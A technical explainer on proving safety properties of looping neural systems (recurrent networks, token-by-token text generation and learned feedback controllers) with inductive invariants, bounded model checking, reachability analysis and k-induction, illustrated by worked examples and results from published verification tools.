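# Inductive invariants for recurrent networks, text generation and learned feedback controllers

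## Loops, reachable states and inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every possible starting state of a system and that no step of the system leaves. The system therefore stays inside the set however long it runs. Computer scientists have used such sets since the 1960s to prove properties of program loops, and the same reasoning applies to neural networks that work in a loop. A recurrent network updates a stored vector of numbers each time a new input arrives. A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and a neural controller repeatedly adjusts a machine as the machine's condition changes. None of these has a built-in last step, so a guarantee about them has to cover runs of every length.

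### A loop of three lines

The following program comes from Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, an account of an algorithm for checking hardware designs:

```
x, y := 1, 1
repeat any number of times:
    x, y := x + 1, y + x
```

Both assignments on the last line happen at once, so y grows by the old value of x. The claim to prove is that y never falls below 1. The first values of (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 7), and a tester who ran the program for a million iterations would find no violation.

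That is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose x instead starts at 1000 and decreases by 1 each iteration, while y still starts at 1 and has the old x added to it. Then y rises to just over 500,000, falls back to 1 after 2,001 iterations, and drops to −1000 on the next. A tester who stopped at 2,000 iterations would have approved a faulty program. Testing for longer doesn't remove the risk, because a larger starting value of x can delay the failure beyond any fixed number of iterations.

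Programmers can prove that a property holds throughout a loop by reasoning about a single pass. The usual practice, as Hoare described it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), was to try a program on a fair variety of cases and, once those worked, believe that it always would. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a statement to every connection in a flowchart and required of each command that, if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out is also true. By induction on the number of commands executed, if the first statement is true at the start, every other statement is true whenever execution reaches it. Hoare turned this into a rule for loops: if an assertion is true before the loop and each pass preserves it, it is true after any number of passes, including none. His example is division by repeated subtraction. The program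 starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Both numbers change at every pass, but the equation x = r + y·q remains true because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) equals r + y·q.

### States, steps and safety

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a rule saying which states can follow which. A state may have several successors, which is how the model represents unknown external inputs. The reachable set contains all states the system can reach from an initial state in any number of steps.

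A safety property is a claim that no reachable state is bad. Lamport, in *Liveness*, characterises safety properties as those whose violation can be shown by a finite portion of an execution, even if the execution is infinite. "The drone never leaves its corridor" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually lands" is not, because no finite stretch of flight refutes it. Claims like the second need a different kind of argument, such as Floyd's for termination, in which some quantity falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. A safety property can also hold trivially, as when a drone stays in its corridor because it never takes off.

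A set of states I proves a safety property if it meets three conditions:

- Initiation: every initial state is in I.
- Consecution: if s is in I and s′ can follow s, then s′ is in I.
- Exclusion: no bad state is in I.

These conditions suffice by induction. Take any run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from an initial state. By initiation, s₀ is in I. If sₖ is in I, then by consecution sₖ₊₁ is too, so sₙ is in I for any n. By exclusion, sₙ is not bad. Every reachable state is the end of some run, so no reachable state is bad. The first two conditions make I an inductive invariant, and exclusion lets us use it to rule out bad states.

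In the three-line program the states are pairs (x, y), and the bad ones have y < 1. The obvious candidate for I is the property itself, y ≥ 1. Initiation and exclusion hold, but consecution fails at x = −1, y = 1, which leads to (0, 0). The program never makes x negative, but the condition y ≥ 1 doesn't rule that out. Adding x ≥ 0 repairs the proof, because if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + 1 ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 1. This argument covers every iteration. For the altered program, in which x counts down, the same attempt fails at x = 0, as it should.

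Every true safety property has an invariant that proves it, because the set of reachable states meets all three conditions. This is the smallest such invariant. The largest is the set of all states from which no run leads to a bad state, and every other one lies between the two. The practical difficulty is finding one with a description short enough to write down and check. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that Radhia Cousot attended a summer school in 1973 where Edsger Dijkstra invented invariants by hand, and afterwards had the idea of calculating them instead, starting with intervals. She and Patrick Cousot developed this idea into abstract interpretation, a theory of proving properties by approximating what a program does. Inferring invariants automatically is still hard for large programs, and the general problem is undecidable,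 meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

### One pass through a network

Feedforward networks do not require these methods. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a feedforward network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function, and its output is the input of the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

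A feedforward verification query consists of a condition P on the input, a network N, and a condition Q on the output. The verifier must determine whether any input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Q usually describes unwanted outputs, so the desired property holds if no such input exists. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(v) + 2·ReLU(−v) from a single input v. Checking whether v ≤ 5 guarantees y < 20 means taking v ≤ 5 as P and y ≥ 20 as Q. The input v = −10 satisfies P and gives y = 20, which satisfies Q, so the guarantee is false.

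A solver can find that answer by checking cases. Each ReLU is either on, passing its argument through, or off, giving 0. Once the solver fixes each ReLU's state, only linear conditions remain. With the first ReLU off and the second on, the conditions are v ≤ 0, y = −2v, v ≤ 5 and y ≥ 20, which any v ≤ −10 satisfies. Linear programming handles each case quickly, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

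The problem is NP-complete. A correct on/off pattern can be checked in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proof that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 had gaps. They guessed an input and ran the network on it, but didn't show that whenever a solution exists, there is one with few enough digits to guess. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by guessing the on/off pattern instead. They also showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, but tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

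The query about a single pass is hard but finite, because each neuron contributes one equation and a solver can finish by checking every activation pattern. Repeated passes remove this guarantee if their number is unbounded. For ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the single-pass question is NP-complete, but that it is undecidable whether some number of passes, with no upper limit, can lead from one given region to another.

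### Three loops with a network inside

To apply the three conditions to a network in a loop, one first has to settle what its state is.

The state of a recurrent network is its hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. Jacoby and colleagues use a toy network with a single such number h, which starts at 0 and becomes max(0, h + x) when the input is x. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 take h through 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If x can be anything between −3 and 3, each h has a range of possible successors. After five steps h is at most 15, but a sixth step can bring it to 18, so the bound h ≤ 15 holds for every five-step run but not for the loop as a whole. Jacoby and colleagues also include the step number in the state, which allows bounds that change with time.

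In text generation, the state is the context, which consists of the prompt and every token added so far. The initial states are the prompts that users may supply. Each step appends one token, so a context has one successor for each token the sampling procedure might pick. A bad state could be a text with an unmatched closing bracket. Unlike a hidden state, this state gets longer at every step.

A controller acts on a plant, the machine or process under control, and the two together form a closed loop. If the controller is a feedforward network, the plant's state is the state of the whole loop. If the controller has memory, the state must also include what the controller has stored, because two runs with the same plant state but different stored values can reach different plant states at the next step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) therefore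 uses the pair of plant state and hidden state. In the paper, e is the rule that advances both by one step, and an invariant I must contain all initial pairs and satisfy e(I) ⊆ I, which means that a step from any pair in I ends in I.

For example, let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature, and let the next deviation be x + u + d, where u is the controller's output and d is a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. If the controller computes u = −0.5x, the next deviation is 0.5x + d. The interval from −1 to 1 passes the consecution test, since every value in it moves to one between −0.7 and 0.7. The interval from −0.3 to 0.3 fails because 0.3 can move to 0.35.

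Consecution concerns a single step, so checking it for a recurrent network is a feedforward verification query. P is the condition that the current state lies in I and the input is permitted, N is the network's single step, and Q is the condition that the next state lies outside I. If the query has no solution, no permitted input can take the state out of I. Jacoby and colleagues pass this query to an ordinary feedforward solver. The same method works for a controller if the plant's rule can be written as linear pieces. It does not carry over directly to text generation, where the state has no fixed size.

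### A true property that is not inductive

Take a recurrent network with two memory units, a and b, and no outside input. With a′ and b′ for the values at the next step, its rule is

a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a),

and it starts at a = 1, b = 0. The property to prove is a ≤ 1. The run goes (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.25), (0.25, 0) and so on, with one nonzero number that changes places at every step and halves every second step. The property is plainly true.

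However, a ≤ 1 is not inductive. Consecution has to hold from every state with a ≤ 1, including (0, 5), whose successor is (5, 0). A step from a state inside the candidate set to one outside it is a counterexample to induction, whether or not the system can ever reach the first state. Floyd had already described this idea for a single command, as values that make the statement on entry true and the statement on exit false.

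Here the network never reaches (0, 5), so the failure is not evidence against the property. *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* (Bradley, 2013) makes the same point about failed induction checks in general. If (0, 5) were reachable, its successor would be too, and a ≤ 1 would be false.

The counterexample shows that the property needs a limit on b too, so we can strengthen it to "a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1". The starting state (1, 0) satisfies this. If b ≤ 1 then a′ = ReLU(b) ≤ 1, and if a ≤ 1 then b′ = ReLU(0.5a) ≤ 0.5. Both bounds therefore still hold after each step, so the original property holds for all time.

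The bound b ≤ 1 is not inductive on its own either, since (10, 0) satisfies it but leads to (0, 5). Bradley gives a program with the same pattern, x, y := x + y, y + x, for which x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 are inductive only as a pair, so a search that tries to establish one fact at a time can get stuck. Any upper limit on b from 0.5 to 1 would have worked. A limit of 1 gives the largest set that proves the property, because from any state with b > 1 the next value of a is too big.

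### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, and an example from Hosseini and colleagues shows where they fail to prove true properties.

Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. At every step it computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and then replaces its memory z, initially 0, with ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). The inputs are never negative, so y₁ cannot exceed y₂ and z stays at 0. The fast method cannot establish this because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number, which loses the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. It finds y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, and concludes that y₁ − y₂ could be as large as 1. Its upper bound on z is therefore 1 after the first step, 2 after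 the second and 3 after the third, so it has to return "unknown" when checking whether z ≤ 2 after three steps.

The bounds describe an over-approximation, a set that contains all the true values and possibly others. If no value in this set violates the property, the property is proved. If one does, the property may still hold. Hosseini and colleagues also give an exact method based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimization over linear constraints with some whole-number variables. Here, those variables record which ReLUs are on. The method keeps the link between y₁ and y₂ and proves the bound, but the search can grow exponentially.

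Their exact method is complete for a fixed number of steps. When the number of steps is unlimited, a search that adds one step at a time will eventually find any violation, but no sound method can prove every true safety property of iterated ReLU networks. If one could, running it alongside the search would decide the question that Bournez and colleagues proved undecidable.

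## Unrolling the loop for a fixed number of steps

One way to verify a recurrent network is to remove its loop by unrolling it for T steps. This means making T copies of the network, one per step, and connecting the hidden units of each copy to those of the next. The first copy receives the initial hidden state, usually all zeros, and every copy has its own input. The result contains no cycles, so any feedforward verifier can analyse it.

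Take the toy network whose hidden state h becomes max(0, h + x) at each step. Unrolled for three steps, it is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(h₂ + x₃).

If P limits each input to between −3 and 3, and Q is h₃ > 9, the query has no solution, which proves h₃ ≤ 9. Unrolling turns one hidden unit into three nodes here. In general, it turns n hidden units into T·n nodes and copies any other layers T times. The network's size grows linearly with T, but the number of on/off patterns grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵀⁿ, which is 2¹⁶⁰ for 16 hidden units and ten steps.

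### What a bounded proof covers

Bounded model checking checks all runs up to a fixed length T. If it finds a bad state, the safety property is false, and the inputs that lead to that state are the evidence. If it finds none, the property holds up to step T but remains unproven after that. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a bounded check can prove an "eventually" property by showing that every run lands within T steps, but cannot disprove it, because a run that is still in the air at step T may land later.

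The property also has to be checked at every step, because a query about the last copy covers only the last step. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether small changes to the input could alter the answer of a small speaker-recognition network. For one of their 25 test inputs, the answer was stable at steps 5 and 15 but could change at steps 10 and 20.

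### The first method for recurrent agents

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) introduced the first verification method for recurrent controllers. Its tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the controller, adds the plant's dynamics at each step and passes the result to a MILP solver.

They compared two ways to build the unrolled network. The first, "input on start", multiplies all the inputs by their weights in the first layer and passes the results along to the steps that use them. The second, "input on demand", passes along the raw inputs and multiplies each one only at the step that uses it. Both compute exactly what the recurrent network computes, but their sizes differ. The test controller had 16 hidden units and balanced a pendulum using two numbers, its angle and angular velocity. An input held for a later step therefore occupies 16 nodes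 in the first construction and two in the second. For eight steps, the first produced 11,130 variables and took the solver between 240 and 693 seconds, while the second produced 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds.

The property required the pendulum to be no more than an angle ε to the left of vertical after a given number of steps. With ε = π/70, about 0.045 radians, the tool found a violation at step 3. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the controller kept pushing it left until it reached −0.046 radians. A developer can retrain the controller on such a trace, so bounded checking is useful even when it cannot provide a full proof.

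### Exact encodings and their cost

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, so each ReLU needs a translation. If y = ReLU(z) and z always lies between −M and M, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·δ, y ≤ z + M·(1 − δ),

where δ is 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. The encoding is exact, but it adds one such choice for every ReLU at every step.

RNSVerify also repeats work. The controller's action at step t depends on everything it has observed, so the tool adds a fresh unrolling of length t at every step t. Ten steps require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the network. The recursive MILP of Hosseini and colleagues instead keeps the hidden state as variables and links each step to the one before, so ten copies are enough. Their full method first finds lower and upper bounds that take little computation. Where these show that a ReLU is always on or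 always off, its δ is fixed. They call this adaptive splitting.

They compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that descends in unpredictable wind, with a controller that has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The question was whether the craft's tilt is below a given angle after t steps. For the tightest angle, π/30 or 6 degrees, the runtimes in seconds were:

| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds and splitting |
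|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | timeout (10,000) | 1,392 | 396 |

Up to step 3, the quickly computed bounds were enough to decide the result. After that the solver had to search, and going from 5 to 10 steps multiplied the runtime by 18 for recursive MILP and by 8 for the full method. Better encodings make longer horizons practical, but ten steps still cover only a short part of a flight.

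### Carrying sets from one step to the next

A verifier can also compute the set of possible hidden states after step 1, use that set to compute the set after step 2, and continue to the horizon, without building the large network.

Tran and colleagues do this exactly, using star sets. A star consists of a centre, several directions and linear constraints on how far points can lie from the centre along each direction. Multiplying a star by a weight matrix, or adding a set of inputs to it, gives another star. A ReLU whose argument could have either sign splits the star in two, so n hidden units can produce up to 2ᵀⁿ stars after T steps. Many of the 25 test inputs needed only one or two stars even at step 20, but the worst needed 3 at step 5, 34 at step 10, 377 at step 15 and 4,181 at step 20, where its check took 378 seconds. On average, the method was still about ten times faster than RNSVerify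 at 20 steps. An approximate version, which keeps a single star and covers both cases of each ReLU with a triangle, is usually much faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

Other methods keep linear bounds. Suppose the toy network's inputs lie between −1 and 1. The argument z of the first ReLU then has the same range, and there

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5.

Replacing the ReLU with these two lines gives h₁ a range of −0.5 to 1, although its true range is 0 to 1. The computed range of the second ReLU's argument, h₁ + x₂, is then −1.5 to 2 instead of −1 to 2. Over this wider interval, the two lines have to be 0.86 apart instead of 0.67. Errors from earlier steps therefore carry over, and each step adds its own unless z cannot change sign, in which case the ReLU is linear and adds no error.

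POPQORN brought this technique to recurrent networks in 2019, and Prover and Cert-RNN followed with tighter enclosures. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's bounds and split the most influential uncertain neurons into a negative and a positive case, so that the ReLU is exact in each. They increased the permitted change to the input until the proofs failed without splitting, then tried splitting at that size. On images cut into sequences of 8 steps, with 64 hidden ReLU units, splitting made 32 of 50 failed proofs succeed. With 32 steps it worked for only 12, and for networks with the smooth activation tanh the number fell from 30 to 4. They attribute the decline to their fixed limit on splits, which removes a smaller share of the error when more steps contribute to it.

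LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they remember, pose an extra problem because they multiply two nonlinear functions together. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) encloses each product between two planes, chosen to minimise the volume and surface area of the space between them. This reduces the error at each step, but some error still carries forward.

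### Controllers and continuous plants

For a controller, the set must also pass through the plant, which usually follows differential equations. Reachability tools alternate between the network and the plant. They start with the set of plant states at one sampling time and compute a set that contains every output the network could give. They then enclose all the states the plant could pass through until the next sampling time, and repeat from the enclosure at that time.

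Precision depends on keeping track of which outputs go with which states. In the room-temperature example, deviations between −1 and 1 end up between −0.7 and 0.7, but adding the ranges of x, u and d loses the link between x and u and gives −1.7 to 1.7. Several tools preserve such links with Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an error interval.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest round of a yearly friendly competition for such tools. Four of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, worked on 12 benchmarks with feedforward controllers and time limits from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously instead of at sampling moments, so its results apply to a slightly different loop. CORA divided the benchmarks into 23 problems and proved 14, disproved 7 and left 2 undecided. It proved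 one of the 14, balancing a pole on a cart, only for a smaller set of starting states.

In one benchmark the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA took about 3 seconds to prove this. It could not prove that a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time". A computed set can grow this way even when the system is stable. One cause is the wrapping effect, in which the set grows because it is turned or sheared and then re-enclosed in the same kind of shape at every step.

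The analysis time also depends on how the controller was trained. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Training for a longer horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build verification into training. They begin with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. At each stage the verifier computes which states the controller could reach, and training penalises any overlap with the unsafe region. They also store starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that training for step 40 does not undo safety at step 10. If one controller cannot cover all starting states, further training produces others for the remaining regions.

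The controllers drove simulated cars and drones. The table gives the number of steps for which the verifier proved them safe from every permitted starting state, next to the best result among five existing training methods.

| Task | Verified training | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
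| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

The gap in lane following is smaller than it looks. One existing method scored only 7, but it was provably safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting regions, and the remaining 0.2% caused the low score. Its average reward was also much higher than the verified controller's, at 383 compared with 214. On the other tasks, the verified controllers' rewards were close to or better than those of the alternatives.

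Wu and colleagues also ran their controllers for full episodes of 500 steps from ten million sampled starting states and saw no violations. For steps 81 to 500 in lane following, these tests are good evidence but not proof. They acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant, but argue that it is more practical because invariants have been very hard to obtain for all but the simplest systems. The proofs are also about a ReLU network that imitates the vehicle, so they apply to a real vehicle only as far as the imitation is accurate.

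### When a bounded proof is enough

A bounded proof is enough for a task that ends, such as landing or parking, if no run reaches a bad state in the first T steps, every run has finished by step T, and the finished state is safe to remain in. A landed craft with its engines off stays where it is, so the set of landed states is an inductive invariant, and the bounded proof only has to cover the descent. A drone that switches off in mid-air at step T would fail the last condition, because it would then fall.

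The horizon has to reach the end of the task. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, a network advises a pilot who is 25 seconds away from passing another aircraft, but the safety requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, so proving it does not show that the aircraft will pass each other safely.

Every machine is eventually switched off, so a long enough horizon would suffice in principle, but it may require too many steps to be practical. The braking benchmark takes 50 control steps to cover 5 seconds, so an hour of driving would take 36,000. A long record of safe steps also doesn't show that failure is far away, as the program that counts down from 1000 illustrates.

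A more careful version of the reply relies on the fact that computers store numbers with finitely many bits. If a system has N possible states, the shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so checking N − 1 steps is enough to find any reachable bad state. But 16 hidden units of 32 bits each have 2⁵¹² possible states. For networks over the real numbers, the reply fails even in principle, because an algorithm that computed a sufficient horizon from the weights could be used to decide the reachability question that Bournez and colleagues proved undecidable.

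Suppose a bounded proof shows that every run starting in a set S stays safe for T steps. If every such run is also back in S at step T, the proof extends to all time, because it applies again to each following block of T steps. The states these runs pass through form an inductive invariant, and T can be small.

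## k-induction: assuming the property for several steps in a row

In ordinary induction, we assume that the current state satisfies the property and show that the next one does too. k-induction strengthens the assumption to cover the last k states. This rules out many of the unreachable states that make a one-step proof fail, often without the need for a stronger invariant. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck described the method for hardware designs in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000).

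### The base case and the step case

A proof by k-induction that every reachable state is good has two parts:

- Base case: the first k states of every run are good.
- Step case: if k consecutive states are good, every state that can follow them is good.

The k states in the step case need not be reachable, but each must be able to follow the one before it. When k = 1, the base and step cases are initiation and consecution, with the property itself as the candidate invariant.

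To see that the method is sound, suppose both cases hold but some run reaches a bad state, and let sₙ be the first one. The base case covers s₀ to sₖ₋₁, so n is at least k. The k states just before sₙ are all good, because sₙ is the first bad one. The step case then implies that sₙ is good, which is a contradiction.

For a recurrent network, the base case and the step case are each a feedforward query on an unrolled network. In the step case, the verifier unrolls k copies of the network, lets the first hidden state take any value, and searches for k good states followed by a bad one. Larger values of k require more computation, as in bounded model checking, but a small k can be enough to prove the property for runs of any length. A property that can be proved with k can also be proved with k + 1, because any k + 1 good states in a row end with k good states in a row.

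### Two steps instead of a second bound

The two-unit network from the first section has the rule a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a) and starts at (1, 0). Its property a ≤ 1 is true but not inductive, because (0, 5) leads to (5, 0). With k = 2 the proof goes through. The base case holds because a is 1 and then 0. For the step case, the value of a two steps later is

a″ = ReLU(b′) = ReLU(0.5a),

which is half of a if a is positive, and 0 otherwise. If a ≤ 1 now, then a ≤ 0.5 two steps later.

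The old counterexample does not work for k = 2. It would need a good state that leads to (0, 5), but b can only become 5 if a was 10.

The earlier proof needed the extra condition b ≤ 1, which the new one contains implicitly. Two states in a row are good exactly when a ≤ 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ 1, which is equivalent to a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1. In general, whenever k-induction succeeds, the good states from which every run stays good for the next k − 1 steps form an inductive invariant. The base case puts every initial state in this set, and the step case ensures that no step leaves it. However, writing the set down may take k − 1 copies of the network, so the invariant can be much harder to read than "b ≤ 1".

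Gurfinkel and Ivrii's *K-Induction without Unrolling* gives an algorithm that extracts an ordinary invariant while using only one copy of the step. One example is a circuit with an output bit x and three internal bits p, q and r, which all start at 1. At each step x becomes 0 if x = 1 and p, q and r are all 0, and otherwise becomes 1. Meanwhile p becomes "p or q", q takes the old value of r, and r becomes 0. The property x = 1 fails ordinary induction at the state where x is 1 and the rest are 0. It succeeds with k = 2 because no state with x = 1 leads to that state. From this the algorithm derives the condition that at least one of p, q and r is 1, which together with x = 1 is inductive.

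### A true property that no k can prove

Now take a network with two units, h and c, whose values are never negative:

h′ = 0.5h + c, c′ = c.

It starts at (0, 0) and stays there, so the property h ≤ 1 is true. Yet k-induction fails for every k.

For k = 3, choose the unreachable state h = 0, c = 0.6. The next values of h are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so three good states lead to a bad one. For k = 10, c = 0.5005 works: h is about 0.99905 in the tenth state and 1.00002 in the eleventh. In general, starting from h = 0 gives

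hₙ = 2c(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

which climbs towards 2c. If c is above 0.5, h eventually passes 1, and the closer c is to 0.5, the longer that takes. For any k, some c just above 0.5 keeps h at or below 1 for k states and then takes it over.

An ordinary invariant is enough to prove the property. If h ≤ 1 and c ≤ 0.5, then h′ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and c′ ≤ 0.5, so "h ≤ 1 and c ≤ 0.5" is inductive. In the first network, a value of b that was too large showed up in a after one step. Here, a value of c that is too large also shows up in h, but no fixed number of steps is always enough for this to happen. Proving c ≤ 0.5 separately and adding it to the assumptions combines the two methods, and k = 1 is then enough.

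### Requiring the states to be different

Plain k-induction can fail to prove a true property even when there are only three states. Suppose the initial state always steps to itself, and an unreachable good state u can step either to itself or to a bad state. Then for every k, the inductive step fails on the sequence of k copies of u followed by the bad state.

Sheeran and colleagues remove such cases by requiring all the states in the sequence to be different. The method is still sound, because a shortest path to a bad state has no repeated states. In the example, this requirement leaves no counterexample for k = 2, because no good state other than u leads to u.

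For finite systems, the extra condition also makes the method complete. A system with N states has no sequence of N + 1 different states, so the step case must hold by k = N. But the solver has to compare every pair of states in the sequence, which takes 55 comparisons for k = 10 and 5,050 for k = 100. The required k can also be far larger than the number of steps needed to reach any state, because a sequence may visit many states before repeating one. Most of the hardware examples that Sheeran and colleagues tried needed a fairly low k. According to Gurfinkel and Ivrii, k-induction remains limited in practice to properties that a small k can prove.

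With real numbers there are infinitely many states, so a sequence can continue forever without repeating one. Requiring the states to be different therefore does not rule out the counterexamples for h and c, because h rises at every step and their states already differ.

### whiRL 2.0: proofs about network controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to neural controllers for computer networks. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, first uses bounded model checking to search for violations up to step k. If it finds none, it tries the step case from arbitrary states. If the step case fails, the tool raises k by one and starts again, until it runs out of time. The previous version used only bounded model checking, so it could rarely prove a property.

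The tool also proves some liveness properties, which require that something good keeps happening. A run violates such a property if it contains no good state from some point on, so for any k it contains k consecutive states that are not good. If the solver shows for some k that no such sequence exists from any starting state, then every k consecutive states include a good one, and the proof needs no base case.

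This proves more than the property requires, because it also shows that the wait is always fewer than k steps. The method fails if every wait is finite but there is no upper bound on all of them. In the h–c network, every start with h = 0 and c above 0.5 eventually takes h above 1, but no single k works for all of these starts.

Aurora, the first controller they studied, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions: how quickly the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of data sent to data arriving. These 30 inputs feed 48 hidden ReLU units and one output, whose sign tells the sender to speed up or slow down. Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties that the earlier version could not:

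- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises the sending rate. The proof took a few seconds with k = 2.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers the rate. The proof took about 4.5 hours with k = 5.

The second proof involves 240 copies of hidden units, compared with 96 for the first.

Aurora's inputs suit k-induction because they form a sliding window. At each step one set of measurements enters and the oldest leaves, so two consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets. Five consecutive inputs contain 14 different sets, or 42 numbers, instead of the 150 that five unrelated inputs would have. The solver can use this overlap to narrow its search. An arbitrary starting window also has a limited effect, because all its measurements are gone after ten steps, whereas the value c in the h–c network never goes away.

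Amir and colleagues treat every state of Aurora as an initial state, since a sender should settle on a good rate from any starting point. The base case is then enough to decide a safety property, because the property holds for all time exactly when no state is bad. A query about a single pass through the network can check this. Since no state is unreachable, Aurora does not show how well k-induction handles counterexamples that start from unreachable states, which were the main difficulty in the previous examples.

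The other k-induction proof concerned Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video. The property was that, when downloads are slow and little video is stored, Pensieve lowers the resolution before the download ends. The earlier version of the verifier had neither proved this nor found a violation. The new version proved it in about 20 minutes with k = 1, which is ordinary induction. The proof assumes that each piece of video lasts 4 seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so the viewer watches video at least as fast as it arrives.

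The tool also searches for what the paper calls invariants, which for Aurora are bounds on the output for a given range of inputs. One search restricts the inputs to excellent conditions and looks for a limit on how sharply Aurora can wrongly cut its rate. It tries a limit, uses the solver to check whether any permitted input breaks it, and halves the remaining range until the limit is precise enough. Another search finds how high the ratio of sent to arriving data must be before Aurora always slows down. Each search takes a few seconds. The bounds hold for every permitted input, so they hold throughout every run, but the search never examines a step from one state to the next. This makes them much easier to find than an inductive invariant for a system with unreachable states.

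Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to similar average rewards and found from the bounds that they behaved differently outside the training data. Some failed to slow down only if the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest, while for others failure depended on the ratios' absolute values.

### Barrier certificates over several steps

A barrier certificate proves safety with a function B that assigns a number to each state. B is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and in the standard form it never increases from one step to the next. Bak (2018), in *t-Barrier Certificates*, adapted k-induction to such proofs in continuous time, and Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, did so for systems that move in discrete steps. One of the resulting definitions allows B to rise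 for a while, under four conditions:

- B is at most 0 on every initial state.
- B is above (k − 1)ε on every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε.
- k steps together do not raise B.

To see why this is enough, we can divide a run into blocks of k steps. B is at most 0 at the start of each block and can rise at most k − 1 times before the next block begins. It therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

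*A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, by Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, uses another version, closer to ordinary k-induction, for systems known only through samples. It requires that if B has been at or below a threshold for k states in a row, it is also at or below that threshold in the next state. In the two-unit network, if the unsafe states are those with a ≥ 1.1, the function B = a satisfies this version with threshold 1 and k = 2. But the function a − 1 fails the version with ε, because a large enough b can raise a by any amount in one step.

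With k-induction, a simpler function may be enough, such as a polynomial of lower degree. However, the "if … then" condition makes the search for the function's coefficients non-convex, so a solver may miss a good solution. In experiments, Murali and colleagues found that raising k was an efficient alternative to collecting more samples.

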